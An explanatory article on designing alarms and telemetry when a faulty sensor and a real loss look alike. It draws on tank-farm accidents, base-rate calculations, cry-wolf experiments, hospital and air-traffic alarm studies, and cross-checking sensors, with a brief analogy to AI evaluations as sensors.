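# Designing alarms and telemetry when operators cannot tell a faulty sensor from a real loss

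## Why one abnormal reading has several explanations

The operator of a fuel depot, a refinery or a nuclear waste site cannot observe the system directly and works largely from numbers on a screen. Each number comes from a sensor, which is anything that turns the state of a system into a reading. Telemetry collects those readings and delivers them to the people or programs that watch the system, and an alarm is a signal that goes off when a reading crosses a set limit. An abnormal reading may mean that the system is failing or that the sensor is, and the two can look the same from the control room.

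A level transmitter measures the height of the liquid in a storage tank and sends the reading to the control room. If the reading falls by a few centimetres overnight, the tank may be leaking. This would be a real loss, meaning a failure of the thing the operator is monitoring. The transmitter may instead have a sensor fault, such as drift, in which its output moves away from the true value although the level has not changed. Or the level may have fallen for a harmless reason, such as a planned transfer of liquid out of the tank.

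An abnormal reading can have many harmless causes. The US rule for underground fuel tanks, *Methods of release detection for tanks* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires a tank tightness test to allow for thermal expansion and contraction, vapour pockets, tank deformation, evaporation, condensation and the height of the water table. For small tanks that staff gauge by hand with a stick, it also requires a period of 36 to 58 hours, depending on the tank, in which nobody adds or removes liquid. This rules out transfers as the cause of a change between the first and second measurements.

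A busy terminal has no such quiet period, and an expected transfer can produce much the same trace as a leak. On the morning of 17 March 2019, a pump seal failed beside a tank holding about 70,300 barrels of a naphtha and butane blend in Deer Park, Texas. The CSB's *Storage Tank Fire at Intercontinental Terminals Company, LLC (ITC) Terminal* (2023), an investigation by the US federal board for chemical accidents, reports that the recorded volume fell by more than 177 barrels in the next half hour. The instruments registered the fall correctly, but it was a quarter of one per cent of the contents, and no reading reached an alarm limit. The control room operator was not watching that tank because no loading or unloading was under way. A ship was due at noon to take the whole contents, and from then on a falling level would have been expected. The vapour ignited at 10 a.m., and the fire destroyed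 fifteen tanks.

Like a level transmitter, an AI evaluation is a sensor because its reading stands in for a quality that nobody can observe directly. It runs a model on a set of tasks and scores the model's behaviour. If the score drops, the model may have become worse, or the grader, often itself a language model (an AI judge), may have changed. The score may also drop because the operator told the model to give shorter answers and the test rewards long ones.

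### Sound and faulty sensors, sound and failing systems

A sensor and the system it monitors can fail independently of each other.

| | System sound | System failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor sound** | Normal reading, or an abnormal one with a harmless cause | Abnormal reading that is true |
| **Sensor faulty** | Abnormal reading with nothing behind it, or a normal one that is right by luck | Abnormal reading that is right by luck, or a normal one that hides the loss |

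Most discussion of false alarms concerns the bottom-left cell of the table. The bottom-right cell is more dangerous because a faulty sensor that reads normal during a real loss gives the operator nothing to question.

A faulty gauge and a real loss of petrol occurred together at the Buncefield oil depot in England on the night of 10 December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an account by the British regulators for major accident hazards, describes a tank filling with petrol while its gauge sent the level to the control room. At 3.05 a.m. the displayed level stopped changing, although petrol kept flowing in. The gauge's three high-level alarms all relied on that reading, so none of them could sound. A separate high-level switch should have shut off the flow, but maintenance staff had left it inoperable. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents before 5.40, and the vapour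 exploded shortly after six. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and supervisors had sometimes got it working again by raising it and letting it settle.

A frozen reading can alert someone who knows that the tank is filling, but a faulty reading can also move. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the level reading fell as the liquid rose. Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower with a transmitter that covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the transmitter's readings with levels that investigators reconstructed. At 11.16 a.m. the reading corresponded to 8.65 feet, while the reconstructed level was 67 feet. By 1.04 p.m. the reading had fallen to 7.9 feet and the reconstructed level had risen to 158 feet. The vapour cloud exploded sixteen minutes later. Staff had already reported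 that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors had put off the repair until after the startup. One high-level alarm had been active since 3.09 that morning, but crews commonly filled the tower past that limit during startups, so the alarm did not distinguish this startup from an ordinary one.

An operator who faces an uncertain reading may dismiss a real loss as a bad reading, or act on a bad reading as if it were a loss, for example by emptying a sound tank or shutting down a plant that is running properly. These errors of decision differ from errors of the alarm, which are false alarms and misses. A false alarm is an alarm with no real loss behind it, and it does limited harm if the operator checks before acting. A miss is a real loss for which no alarm sounds, and dismissing a true alarm has, in effect, the same result.

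### How often an alarm is right

Whether believing an alarm is reasonable depends on a quantity that designers do not usually quote. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, distinguish two measures of a detector's performance from two measures of how far the person who receives its output can rely on it. All four are calculated from the same counts, which include hits (alarms during a real loss) and correct rejections (silence when there is no loss).

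- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)
- False-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)
- Positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- Negative predictive value = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

The hit rate is the share of real losses that set off the alarm, while the positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to a real loss. People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, and the two can differ greatly. Manzey and colleagues argue that operators learn the predictive values through experience, because they encounter a series of alarms and silences, but do not get the same feel for the underlying hit and false-alarm rates.

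What connects the two pairs of measures is the base rate, the share of cases in which there really is a loss. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

Positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, the second term makes up most of the denominator. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1990) required automatic tank gauges to have at least a 95% probability of detecting a leak of 0.2 gallons an hour, and no more than a 5% probability of raising a false alarm. Suppose that inspectors use gauges that just meet this standard to test 10,000 tanks once, and that 1% of the tanks are leaking. The gauges detect 95 of the 100 leaks, but they also flag 5% of the 9,900 sound tanks, which is 495. Of the 590 alarms, 95 are real, a positive predictive value of 16%.

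One per cent is a reasonable estimate of the share of tanks that develop a leak in a year. EPA's *Semiannual Report of UST Performance Measures* (2025) lists 4,307 confirmed releases in the US in the year to September 2025, and the 2026 edition lists 534,189 active tanks. That is about 0.8 releases per 100 tanks, though a release may be confirmed long after the leak began. But the rule requires a gauge test at least every 30 days. If leaks start evenly through the year and each test catches nearly all of them, only about one tank in 1,200 has a new leak at any given test, and the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real leaks) falls below 2%. This assumes that gauges give false alarms at the full 5% rate allowed, though a good gauge may have a lower rate.

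Even a sensitive detector can produce mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. If 1% of tanks are leaking and the detector catches 95% of leaks, the false-alarm rate has to drop just below 1% before half of the alarms are real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that warning devices often have a low positive predictive value, even with high sensitivity and very strict thresholds, because dangerous conditions are so rare. Manzey and colleagues varied how often critical events occurred in their experiments to produce alarms that were right anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time.

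In the same experiments, the negative predictive value moved in the opposite direction, falling from 0.98 where critical events were rare to 0.41 where they were common. A high negative predictive value is therefore less reassuring than it looks. In the 10,000-tank example, 99.95% of the silent gauges are on intact tanks. Disconnected gauges, which would never raise an alarm, would still have a negative predictive value of 99%, because 99% of the tanks are intact.

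### The tank, with numbers

The calculation so far treats false alarms as a property of the detector, without specifying their cause. For the tank with the falling level, naming the cause is more useful. In this illustrative example, the tank has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, and its transmitter has a 20% chance of developing a fault. A low reading follows 95% of leaks but only 30% of faults, since a faulty transmitter can also drift upwards or freeze. The example leaves out transfers and all other causes for now, and assumes that a leak and a fault in the same year are rare enough to ignore.

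- Low reading because of a leak: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095
- Low reading because of a fault: 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06
- Probability of a leak, given a low reading: 0.0095 / 0.0695 ≈ 0.14

Among 10,000 such tanks, 695 show a low reading during the year, and 95 of those are leaking. (Allowing for tanks with both problems moves the answer by about a tenth of a percentage point.)

An operator could give a low reading too much weight or too little. Six in seven low readings come from a faulty transmitter, so a crew that has chased several of them will come to expect a bad instrument. But a low reading also raises the probability of a leak from 1% to 14%, so it still warrants attention. Whether 14% justifies emptying the tank depends on how much harm would come from emptying it needlessly and how much from ignoring a real leak. A second measurement, such as a dipstick reading, would change that probability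 before anyone had to decide.

In this example, reducing transmitter faults would help more than detecting more leaks. A transmitter that registered every leak, instead of 95% of them, would raise the probability that a low reading indicates a leak only from 13.7% to 14.3%. Cutting the yearly probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.02 would raise it to 61%. If unlogged transfers caused low readings in a further 5% of tanks, the probability would fall to about 8%.

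### Why a different threshold does not settle it

Setting the threshold so that the alarm waits for a larger fall reduces false alarms when they come from small random scatter and leaks produce larger falls. The eCFR's requirements for methods that look for leaks statistically in stock records are based on that difference. These methods must be able to detect a leak of 0.2 gallons an hour, and their threshold must be no higher than half the smallest leak they can detect. This puts the threshold between the scatter around zero and the leak.

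Raising the alarm threshold does not help when a leak and a drifting transmitter produce falls of the same size. Suppose the operator demands a fall twice as large, and that this screens out half of the low readings from leaks and half of those from faults. The probability of an alarm caused by a leak becomes 0.00475, and that of an alarm caused by a fault becomes 0.03. The probability of a leak, given an alarm, is still 14%, and the alarm now misses more than half of the leaks. Because a threshold sorts readings only by size, it cannot separate leaks from faults if size is unrelated to the cause. The operator needs some other information that differs between the two.

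The liquid level in C-111, an underground radioactive waste tank at the Hanford Site in Washington state, fell by 8.5 inches between October 1965 and December 1969, equivalent to 23,400 gallons. Four teams reviewed the record in 1980 and 1981, and three of them recommended classing the tank as a confirmed leaker. They had ruled out evaporation because they believed the waste was cooler than 100°F. *Tank 241-C-111 Leak Assessment Report* (Washenfelder, Baide and colleagues, 2008) reached the opposite conclusion without any better measurement of the level. Old process records showed that the tank had received heat-generating waste, which had brought its contents to 190°F by September 1964. A modest flow of saturated air out of the tank, together with contraction as the waste cooled, would account for the whole drop. Radiation logs from monitoring wells around the tank, which began in 1975,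 also showed no sign of a leak. The case for evaporation is strong but indirect, because the last temperature record predates the fall by a year.

Confirming that an instrument works rules out only one explanation for an abnormal reading. When the level in another Hanford tank, T-111, was falling in early 2013, staff inspected the equipment and confirmed that it was working, according to Northwest News Network's *Possible Leak At Hanford Nuclear Reservation* (2013). The Department of Energy still could not give the cause. It took most of a year, and a comparison of video, temperatures and levels, to conclude that T-111 was the only one of six suspected tanks with an active leak, according to Northwest News Network's *Energy Department Says Leaking Tank At Hanford Stabilizing* (2013). Liquid had evaporated from the other five.

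Sometimes even further information is not good enough to establish whether a tank leaked. Exchange Monitor's *Upon further review, DOE cites another Hanford tank leak* (2024) reports that the department found tank T-101 was "more likely than not" leaking. A review of leak estimates at the Hanford Site estimates that tank U-101, where levels fell in 1960 and the surveillance data appear unreliable, lost between zero and 30,000 gallons.

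## How people respond to alarms they can and cannot check

An operator who has investigated several alarms and found nothing may respond to the next one slowly, or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments, it appears when participants have only the alarm to go on and nearly disappears when they can check other evidence before deciding. It partly returns when they are busy.

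### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 paid students, who played the operator of a chemical plant. An automatic monitor inspected about six containers of finished product a minute and showed a green or red light for each. The participant had five seconds to send the container for rework with a few mouse clicks or let it pass. At the same time, participants had to order chemicals, using mental arithmetic. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, while a correct order earned 1.5.

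The monitor was poor, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 in all five groups. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, from 5% in one group to 81% in another, which raised the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are right) from 0.1 to 0.9. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the monitor erred.

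The 56 participants in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. Of the 21 whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 answered almost all of them. Of the other 35, whose alarms were right at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored the rest, and three answered every one.

Someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones can answer all of them, none of them, or a proportion. Psychologists call it probability matching when a person answers about 30% of alarms because about 30% are true. If the person picks which alarms to answer at random, the chance of a correct decision is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. The first term covers true alarms the person answers, and the second covers false alarms the person ignores.

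| Share of alarms that are right | Correct decisions if the operator answers all | ... answers none | ... matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |

People commonly match their response rate to how often the alarm is right, although matching never beats the better of the two all-or-nothing strategies. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, reported that about 90% of their participants matched and about 10% went to an extreme. In the Berlin experiment, however, 35 of the 56 participants answered nearly all alarms or nearly none. The average response rates of the groups with unreliable alarms still looked like matching, but only because they combined people who ignored every alarm with people who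 answered many. Those who did answer a proportion mostly answered more often than matching would predict. They answered 20% of alarms when the alarms were right 10% of the time, and 66% when the alarms were right half the time.

People seem to match more by intuition than by policy. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, a study of choices with money at stake, found that people match even when there is no pattern to exploit. Many of them rate the all-or-nothing strategy as better once somebody describes it to them. Manzey and colleagues suspect that their participants were reluctant to leave an alarm unanswered and settled on a compromise.

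That reluctance can be reasonable. An operator who ignores every alarm when 10% are right is correct nine times in ten but misses every failure. Counting correct decisions treats a needless response and a missed failure as equally bad, as the experiment's scoring did. If a missed failure is 20 times as bad as a needless response, responding is better when more than one alarm in 21 is right. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend requiring operators in plants and aircraft, where misses can be disastrous, to respond to every alarm that nobody can check. Airline pilots already follow such a rule for collision-avoidance alarms.

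The cry-wolf effect can also make people respond more slowly. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how reaction time varied with how often the warnings were right. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most responses were immediate when at least 39% of warnings were right, and they became clearly slower at 25%.

Participants' stated trust in an alarm was a poor guide to how often they answered it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed what appears to be the same group of 56. How often participants thought the alarm was right predicted how often they answered it (a correlation of 0.65). Their trust ratings were more weakly related to how often they answered (0.35) and did not explain the link between perceived reliability and response. Trust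 was lowest for alarms that were right half the time, and higher for alarms that were nearly always wrong, so participants may have been rating how predictable the alarm was. They also overestimated the reliability of the least reliable alarms and underestimated that of the most reliable.

### What a check changes, and what it costs

The second experiment added a "check" button that opened an always accurate heat image of the container. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the participant could not order chemicals. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check when the alarm was most ambiguous and to keep ignoring alarms that were nearly always false.

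The 80 participants checked most of their alarms in every group except the one whose alarms were right 90% of the time. Alarms were right 10% of the time for one group of 16 people and 30% of the time for another 16. Of these 32 people, none ignored 90% of their alarms, and only two ignored more than half. The groups with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions about them, with 98% correct in the 10% group compared with 87% in the 90% group. People with reliable alarms often responded without checking.

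The checks took time from the other job. In the three groups whose alarms were right at most half the time, participants without a check sent an average of 74.7 correct orders, and those with one sent 60.5. By a rough calculation, participants in the group with the worst alarms checked too much under the rules of the game. A hundred containers gave about 42 alarms, of which four were true. Checking produced about three more correct decisions than ignoring every alarm would have, and each was worth four points (two gained instead of two lost), or 13 points altogether. Sending 14 fewer orders meant 21 fewer points, though this comparison is between different people and uses an average over three groups. If a caught failure had been worth seven points instead of four, they would have checked about the right amount.

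Participants were also more willing to risk reworking a good container than passing a bad one, although either mistake lost them two points. They often responded to a 90% reliable alarm without checking, accepting a 10% chance of reworking a good container. They hardly ever ignored a 10% reliable alarm, which would have meant accepting a 10% chance of passing a bad one. They may have applied the values of a real plant to the game, or they may have found it easier to be wrong when following the alarm. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

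In the third experiment, participants had to inspect pressure as well as temperature to check an alarm, which took about 14 seconds. The 60 new participants checked somewhat less often overall, but checking was still the most common response until alarms were right 90% of the time. Only three people ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The group sent an average of 59.0 correct orders, about the same as participants in the second experiment had sent in their first session.

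Extra work reduced performance more than slower checks did. In the fourth experiment, another 60 participants used the eight-second check while also opening and closing valves in the right sequence to exchange coolant, and their correct orders fell to 49.7. The group whose alarms were right 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. When alarms were right 70% of the time, people mostly responded without checking. Participants still usually checked only when alarms were right 30% or 50% of the time.

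In the last two experiments, people tolerated a slow check, at least for a quarter of an hour, but stopped checking when a third task competed for their attention. A control room that installs good diagnostic screens and then cuts the shift from three operators to two may therefore lose much of the screens' benefit.

### Acting on alarms and staying passive in silence

Operators can take information from a detector's silence as well as from its alarms. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and doing nothing while the detector is silent "reliance". Meyer (2001) proposed this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. In its simple form, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. If so, an operator who has stopped believing the alarm may still take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

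The first Berlin experiment fits that account well. Among the 35 people whose alarms were right at most half the time, 16 ignored nearly every red light, yet all 35 left nearly every green light alone. Some participants stopped relying on green lights, but only when those lights were often wrong. When bad containers were so common that 59% of green lights were false, two of the ten participants treated almost every green light as an alarm.

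Researchers disagree about whether false alarms reduce only compliance. Schuler's doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), describes the conflicting results. In a flight simulation by Dixon and Wickens (2006), false alarms and misses had largely separate effects. A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave one group an alarm whose only errors were false alarms and another group an alarm whose only errors were misses. Both alarms were 60% reliable. Misses reduced reliance, as expected, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The false-alarm group also did worse at a tracking task than people who had no alarm. A plausible reason is that people who decide a detector is bad stop caring which way it errs and start watching the raw data.

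The Berlin experiments do not settle whether false alarms damage reliance. Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that they do, but had not designed the experiments to look for it. The base rate changed both predictive values at once, so in the groups with the most false alarms, silence was also the most reliable sign that nothing was wrong.

An alarm that misses malfunctions may save operators no attention, even if they detect as many malfunctions as they would with a better alarm. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tracked the eyes of 65 engineering students in a flight simulation. The alarm gave no false alarms, but in the worst condition it missed 5 of every 16 malfunctions. By the last of three sessions, the students with this alarm detected about as many malfunctions as those with better ones. They did so by watching the gauges as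 much as students with no alarm did.

People also start checking all-clear signals when only a small share of them are wrong. In the second Berlin experiment, participants checked none of the green lights when 2% of those lights were shown for a bad container, while the next group, with 7%, checked about 40%. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, the same difference raised checks only to about 9%.

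Schuler pooled results of this kind in a meta-analysis. People complied with alarms more when alarms had a higher predictive value (regression coefficient 0.74), and relied on silence more when silence did (0.89). They cross-checked more as the detector got worse. This effect appeared stronger for unreliable silence (−0.90) than for unreliable alarms (−0.52), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The evidence that people tend to check bad alarms instead of ignoring them therefore comes from more than one laboratory. However, most of it comes from simulations in which the experimenter knows the truth and tells the participant soon afterwards.

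If designers must choose between more misses and more false alarms, some results support accepting more false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task while an imperfect alert monitored traffic. They were more accurate and tracked better with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. The false alarm rate was moderate and the pilots had a traffic display to look at, so the result is weak evidence about alarms that are wrong 99 times in 100.

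### Hospital wards

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms and found 88.8% of them false.

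One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the recording channels, caused 45% of those 12,671 alarms. But even if every true alarm had come from the other patients, only about a fifth of their alarms would have been true. Among ventricular fibrillation alarms, 32% were false, compared with 97% of alarms for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm.

Even true alarms often required no action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal heart rhythm. Only 12 of the episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. For a nurse, a true alarm that requires no action is hard to distinguish from a false one.

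Drew and colleagues wrote that it was no surprise if staff ignored such alarms, but they did not measure how staff responded. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues, 2017) measured this with cameras in a children's hospital. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, the study covered 551 hours of video, 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 (one in 235) needed any action. The median response time, after statistical adjustment, was 10.4 minutes.

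HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the nurses still reached a patient with a lethal-arrhythmia alarm in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They had evidently learned to sort alarms by type before deciding whether to go. Response time also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, which compounds to a threefold increase over eight hours. This resembles the effect of workload in the laboratory, although an observational study cannot separate tiredness from other changes during a shift.

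In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, an earlier video study by the same group, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for the cry-wolf effect more directly. They counted the clinically unimportant alarms each patient had set off in the previous two hours, and timed responses when no clinician was in the room. Nurses responded more slowly when the count was higher. This fits the laboratory findings, but patients who set off many alarms may also give nurses more to do. In the later study, the group thought years of exposure might matter more than the last two hours.

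Nurses who don't respond to an alarm aren't necessarily neglecting it. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on a general paediatric ward did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, and that they had often judged that the patient needed no further assessment or treatment. A nurse who has just left a healthy-looking child has already made the cross-check. Response rates alone don't show whether nurses have made this check or stopped paying attention to alarms.

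Telling staff to handle alarms better has had a modest effect where researchers have tried it. In an intensive-care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses investigated and dealt with 38.9% of alarms before receiving written guidance and 46.9% afterwards. They still silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off more than half. More recent research relies on questionnaires. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Trust ratings only weakly predicted behaviour in Berlin, and a fatigue questionnaire may also be a poor predictor of who answers an alarm late.

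### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers are the best-known exception to the cry-wolf effect. Their conflict alert sounds when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks around 495 alerts from US control centres to determine which alerts were true and whether the controller had changed an aircraft's path. The study classed 45% of the alerts as false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

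Controllers left more alerts unanswered in centres with more false alerts. The researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, or that controllers in those centres reacted more slowly. Controllers are right to leave a false alert unanswered. They had often turned one of the aircraft before the alert sounded, because they were watching the traffic and saw the conflict coming.

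This finding is more consistent with the laboratory results than it first seems. About half of the alerts were true, which is above the level at which Getty and colleagues saw responses slow down, and the controllers had a display on which to check them. The Berlin experiments that allowed checking give no reason to expect a strong cry-wolf effect under those conditions. When checking was difficult because the paths of two aircraft were harder to picture, the controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received.

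Other air traffic alerts are much less reliable. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US en-route centres were nuisances. The estimate is based partly on how often controllers responded, so it cannot show whether they were right when they did not respond. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts at a West African control centre over 11 months to be false. The reassuring result from the US centres does not extend to alerts that are so rarely correct.

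### Expert operators and imperfect checks

The students in Berlin needed only a few clicks to respond to an alarm, whereas an operator may have to stop a plant, so the students probably complied more readily than an operator would. But they lost only two points for a miss, so operators have more reason to check. In the group with the worst alarms, a red light came on about every 24 seconds, while the West African controllers had fewer than one alert a day. Nobody has shown that alarms that are usually false have the same effect when they are also infrequent.

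Students also learned the reliability of their alarms under ideal conditions, from a buzzer and a table of exact figures. An operator who ignores an alarm may never find out whether it was true. Even when people do find out, they learn slowly from experience. In ship-classification experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, which Schuler reviews, participants at first used a computer aid too little and were slow to adjust. They reduced their use of a good aid that got worse more than they increased their use of a poor one that improved. If the same is true of alarms, operators will continue to rely too little on a sensor after it has been repaired.

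Expertise helps mainly because the operator already knows something about the situation before the alarm sounds. The controllers were already following the aircraft and the nurses knew their patients, but the students had nothing to go on until the light changed. Experts lose that advantage when their attention is elsewhere. The operator at Deer Park, for example, was not watching the leaking tank.

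The heat image in the experiments was never wrong, and few real checks are that good. If 10 of 100 alarms are true, and the operator checks them all with a method that is wrong one time in ten, the operator will confirm nine true alarms and dismiss one, and will dismiss 81 false alarms and confirm nine. That makes 90 correct decisions, the same number as ignoring every alarm, but the operator catches nine failures instead of none. Half of the 18 confirmed alarms are still false.

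It is not known whether people would keep checking under those conditions. Manzey and colleagues left open how much a check must reduce uncertainty to prevent the cry-wolf effect. An operator who finds nothing wrong after half of the confirmations might come to treat the check as the students in the first experiment treated the alarm. Worse, the operator might take the check as final and never return to the one real failure that it wrongly ruled out.

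That arithmetic assumes that the check errs independently of the alarm, and in Drew and colleagues' intensive-care units it often did not. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity through seven channels, called leads, but displayed only two. Movement such as brushing teeth could contaminate six of the seven with a pattern that looked like a lethal rhythm. The clean lead was often not on the screen, so a nurse who checked the monitor would probably have seen the same false pattern that triggered the alarm. With all seven leads visible, the researchers could classify 94% of the alarms without any other measurement. At Buncefield the shared error hid a real overfill instead of raising a false alarm, because anyone who checked the displayed level would have read the stuck gauge.

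## Comparing measurements to find out which one is wrong

In the tank example, a low level reading means there is a 14% chance of a leak, and an operator needs other evidence to change that estimate much. It can come from a second sensor of the same type, a sensor that measures something different, or a model that predicts what the reading should be. Duplicate sensors require the least knowledge of the system, and a model requires the most. Any of these comparisons can mislead if the readings share an error.

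### Duplicate sensors

Redundancy means having more than one way to learn the same quantity. The simplest form is a second identical transmitter. If the two readings differ by more than their normal scatter, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which. With three transmitters, the operator can trust the two that agree or take the middle value. Suppose they read 6.02, 6.01 and 5.70 metres. The mean is 5.91, about 10 centimetres too low, while the middle value is 6.01. A single faulty transmitter cannot push the middle value outside the range of the two good ones, however wrong its reading is.

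The Airbus A330 has three pitot probes, which are tubes that face the airflow and measure its pressure, and three separate computers that each calculate an airspeed. The flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one value moves too far from the other two, the flight control computers reject it and use the average of the remaining pair. If those two then diverge, no majority is left, so the flight control computers reject both and switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

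Extra sensors also bring extra faults. If each transmitter has a 20% chance of a fault in a year, as in the tank example, and the faults are independent, a tank with one transmitter has a fault in 20% of years and a tank with three has at least one in 49% of years. If each fault lasts a month before repair, a single transmitter is wrong 1.7% of the time, but two or more of the three are wrong at once only 0.08% of the time. Without repairs, the chance that at least two of the three have failed by the end of the year is 10%. Three transmitters are therefore much less useful if the operator leaves the first faulty one in place.

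Some plants cannot add duplicate sensors. *A Probabilistic Model for Sensor Validation* (Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera, 2013) points out that adding sensors to a pressure vessel might weaken its walls.

### Checking heart alarms against the pulse

A disturbance that affects one kind of sensor may leave another kind unaffected. Intensive-care monitors detect heartbeats using an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* explains that if the electrodes fall off, the ECG shows no beats, just as it would if the heart had stopped. If the heart was still pumping, a finger clip that measures the pulse with light, or a catheter that measures blood pressure in an artery, would still detect a pulse.

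PhysioNet, a service that shares medical recordings with researchers, ran an open contest in 2015 to see how many false alarms such checks could remove. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes the contest's 1,250 alarms, which came from four hospitals in the US and Europe and covered five life-threatening heart rhythms. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and they judged 64% false. Every recording had two ECG channels and at least one pulse signal.

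The 38 teams wrote programs that kept or silenced each alarm on the basis of the five minutes before it sounded. They could practise on 750 alarms, and the organisers scored them on the other 500, which they kept hidden. The score treated silencing a true alarm as five times as bad as keeping a false one:

Score = 100 × (true kept + false silenced) / (true kept + false silenced + false kept + 5 × true silenced)

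Of the 500 hidden alarms, 157 were true. A program that kept every alarm would have scored 31, and one that silenced every alarm would have scored 30.

*Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford and colleagues, 2015), which sets out the contest's rules, describes a simple program offered as a starting point. The program calculated the heart rate from the blood pressure signal, or from the finger pulse if there was no pressure signal. If the signal was clean and the rate contradicted the alarm, the program silenced the alarm. A missing pulse looks much like a poor signal, so the program kept alarms for a stopped heart unless it found a good pulse.

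This simple program silenced 38% of the false alarms, but also 14% of the true ones, and scored 45. The organisers had warned that it was particularly unsuitable for ventricular tachycardia, which accounted for 45% of alarms. Five abnormal beats within 2.4 seconds are enough to meet its definition, and a heart rate does not show where in the heart the beats start.

The winning program silenced 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones, for a score of 81.4. On the hidden alarms, that raises the positive predictive value from 31% to about 78%, but it silences the alarms for about 13 real emergencies. When programs could use another 30 seconds of data after the alarm, the best one silenced 80% of the false alarms and only 1% of the true ones. Clifford and colleagues suggested this result might prompt a review of how long a monitor may wait before sounding an alarm.

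The organisers also tried combining the programs by vote. A simple majority of all 38 final entries scored only 60, because many of them were weak. A vote of the best 13 scored 84.3, higher than any individual program, but the organisers had used the hidden alarms to settle on 13, so this score is somewhat inflated. Voting works best when most of the programs are good and they make different mistakes.

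According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, every method in the contest estimated signal quality in some form. Later work shows why this is useful. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) used a newer collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms. The researchers trained a neural network to classify alarms and simultaneously reproduce the patient's blood pressure through a simple model of blood flow. A loose electrode can create what looks like a dangerous rhythm on the ECG but doesn't affect blood flow, so the second task discouraged the network from relying on such patterns.

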